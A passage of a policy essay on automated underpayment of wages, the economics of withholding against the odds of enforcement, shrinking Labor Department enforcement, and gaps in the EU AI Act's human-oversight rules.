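By count, nearly three quarters of the errors favor patients. Someone who checked only the denials would correctly report that the insurer wrongly refuses care, but would miss the wrong approvals. An insurer that believes its critics are unfair therefore has good reason to check approvals too. But the counts don't measure harm, and a wrong denial may harm a patient far more than a wrong approval costs the insurer.

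Blind reviewers also need evidence that the first reviewer didn't use. Many of Michigan's investigators repeated the computer's wage averaging, and a blind reviewer who did the same would have agreed with the computer and the investigator. At the reversal rates in the agency's later review, a random sample of ten computer findings would have included eight or nine that didn't hold up, and a sample of ten investigator findings would have included four or five. Some of those reversals were automatic, so the true number of bad findings may have been lower. Even so, the agency could have discovered in its first month that something was badly wrong by checking samples like these.

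It may also help to have outsiders do some of the rechecking, as in Gujarat.

### Does it pay to look?

If these checks are so cheap, an employer that doesn't run them may have little to gain from the answer.

Suppose an operator withholds an amount *W* and has to repay *m* times that amount if it gets caught. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, the expected cost is *p* × *m* × *W*. Withholding is profitable when that cost is less than *W*, which happens when *p* is below 1 ÷ *m*. Under double damages, *m* is 2, so withholding is profitable when *p* is below one half.

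The value of *m* varies by case. Doubling and interest raised the rounding part of the Providence judgment to about 2.4 times the jury's award, which lowers the threshold to 41 percent. The casino company in Tippett's example settled for a little under half of what the workers' expert said they had lost. If the expert was right, *m* was about 0.5, and the company still came out ahead before legal fees.

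Since June 2025, *m* has been 1 in many federal cases. The US Department of Labor (2025) announced that it would no longer seek the extra damages in cases it handles without going to court, arguing that Congress allowed only judges to award them. An employer in such a case pays only what it originally owed, but later. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, the department may still ask for double damages when it sues.

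Time limits also help the employer. Under the FLSA, workers can normally recover two years of back pay, or three if the violation was willful. If an employer underpays its staff by $100,000 a year for six years before anyone challenges it, it keeps $600,000, of which the workers can normally recover $200,000, or $300,000 if the violation was willful. Legal fees and damage to its reputation reduce the employer's gain, since an employer that loses normally pays the workers' lawyers as well as its own.

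| What the employer pays if caught | Total | Withholding pays if the chance of getting caught is |
|---|---|---|
| Two years of back pay | $200,000 | anything, even 100% |
| Two years, doubled | $400,000 | anything, even 100% |
| Three years, doubled | $600,000 | below 100% |
| Three years, doubled, plus $500,000 in legal fees | $1.1 million | below 55% |
| The same, plus $1 million in lost business | $2.1 million | below 29% |

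Without the fees and the lost business, the employer would never lose money by underpaying for six years. State law can change this by letting workers claim unpaid wages from further back, as in the Missouri claim against Saint Luke's.

The table unrealistically treats a company as a single person who calculates the odds. Plenty of employers pay correctly without doing so, and those that underpay may never have decided to. Tippett and colleagues also note that supervisors who trim hours work against their employer's long-term interest, because trimming helps them meet this quarter's budget but exposes the company to a lawsuit years later. They compare this to the scandal at the bank Wells Fargo, which faced heavy fines and fired about 5,300 people, less than 2 percent of its staff, over accounts that employees had opened without customers' permission. A penalty against the company may have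 no effect on the supervisor who approves the time cards.

Courts often treat poor records as evidence that an employer acted willfully, which can add a third year of back pay and makes double damages more likely.

The Labor Department also lets employers report their own underpayment through its Payroll Audit Independent Determination program, which it relaunched in fiscal 2025. Employers that do so repay the wages "without additional penalties," according to the US Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. This makes checking for underpayment less risky. But reporting costs *W*, and staying quiet has an expected cost of *p* × *m* × *W*, so on money alone an employer should report only if *p*, the chance of getting caught, is above 1 ÷ *m*, the same threshold as before. The program will probably appeal most to employers that already expect trouble or that want to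 pay what they owe.

### How likely are outsiders to find out?

The federal government had 611 wage investigators in May 2025, the fewest since at least 1973 and about half as many as in 1978. These figures come from *Number of federal wage and hour investigators is at a historic low*, by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favors stronger enforcement. Buyouts and early retirements may have reduced the number since then, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wage-Hour Penalties Surge by Millions as DOL Closes Fewer Cases* (2026).

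These investigators enforce laws that protect nearly 155 million workers in more than 12 million workplaces, or about 250,000 workers per investigator. *Congress has long underfunded worker protection agencies* (Economic Policy Institute, 2026) reports that they closed 28,589 cases in fiscal 2016 but only 16,924 in fiscal 2025. The 2025 total is about one case for every 700 workplaces, and some of those cases concern child labor or visas. In June 2026 a House committee approved cutting the division's budget from $260 million to $235 million for 2027.

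One in 700 is far below any threshold in the example, but it is an average, and the agency doesn't choose workplaces at random. It says it concentrates on serious and systematic violations. In fiscal 2025 it assessed nearly $318 million in back pay and penalties, a third more than the year before, while closing fewer cases. But according to Bloomberg Law's analysis, only 18 percent of that money came from violations found in 2025, so much of the increase came from earlier work.

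Private lawsuits and state agencies raise the odds that workers recover lost wages. The Economic Policy Institute's *Nearly $1 billion in stolen wages was recovered for workers in 2025* counts recoveries through federal, state and local agencies and class actions, and estimates that employers take more than $50 billion a year from low-wage workers. By those figures, workers get back about two cents on the dollar. The estimate of losses is much less certain than the count of recoveries, and it covers many practices besides rounding and meal deductions. Even if it were ten times too high, workers would recover only about 20 cents on the dollar.

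Complaints are a poor way to find these errors, because people don't complain about lost minutes they can't see. Yet many US Department of Labor investigations start with complaints, according to its website. GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress, also found that the number of investigators in the department's Wage and Hour Division fell by 25 percent from 2010 to 2019, and that the division kept up its casework partly by not investigating low-priority complaints.

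The division may now rely on complaints less than it used to. Cardman (2015) reported in *DOL Ramping Up Investigations of Employers That Use Independent Contractors, Temp Agencies* that the division had started just over 43 percent of the previous year's investigations on its own initiative, up from 35 percent five years earlier. The latest budget request gives 81 percent for "initiative compliance actions" in fiscal 2025. The department doesn't define the term there, but if it means cases that the agency chose itself, the change is promising for finding hidden errors, because an investigator who asks for the exact punch times can find a rounding loss that no worker would have reported.

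Many workers can't bring a class action because they have signed agreements to take disputes to individual arbitration. Catherine Ruckelshaus of the National Employment Law Project, which advocates for workers, says in Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Federal Workforce Cuts Hit Labor Department Enforcement* that the Labor Department is sometimes "the only game in town" for these workers.

Limiting employees to individual claims greatly reduces what an employer repays when each loss is small. Rounding cost the average Providence employee $262. If those employees had been limited to individual arbitration, and one in a thousand had brought a claim and won double damages, Providence would have repaid 0.2 percent of what it withheld, plus the cost of the arbitrations.

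### What the oversight rules leave out

If outsiders seldom look, a law could require better checking inside the organization. Two recent texts on AI call for human oversight.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. These requirements address the reviewer's information and power to act, two of the things that nominal review lacks. But Article 14 doesn't address whether the reviewer or the reviewer's employer gains from an error. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, it requires two people to confirm a match, but both can work for the same organization. An insurer could also give its doctors the ability to override a system while using a monthly scorecard to discourage them from doing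 so.

Article 14 also doesn't apply yet to AI used in employment. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027, for standalone systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines first. Even after those dates, ordinary time rounding will probably fall outside the act, which is aimed at systems that infer their outputs rather than follow a fixed rule that a person wrote.

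Besides wrongly deducted lunches, the US Department of Labor's 2024 bulletin on AI describes other ways software can undercount hours, which favors the employer. A program might treat someone waiting for the next task as idle. A location tracker might start a construction worker's day at the building site, even though the employer had asked the worker to collect tools at headquarters first. Yet the bulletin's guidance on wages doesn't say who should oversee the software, or whether that person may also be responsible for keeping labor costs down.

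The US Department of Labor's *Field Assistance Bulletins* page now lists the bulletin as withdrawn. It had disappeared from the department's website by February 2025, after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, according to Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025). The withdrawal removed advice to the department's field staff but did not change the law.

The Defense Department does consider the reviewer's interest when it advises against letting supervisors with budgets edit time cards. Tippett and colleagues wanted the Labor Department to scrutinize employers' timekeeping procedures similarly, and to prohibit rounding altogether. Enforcement would be a problem, because workers can't sue over a breach of the FLSA's recordkeeping rules alone. Unless Congress changed that, the same 600 or so investigators would have to enforce any new recordkeeping rules.
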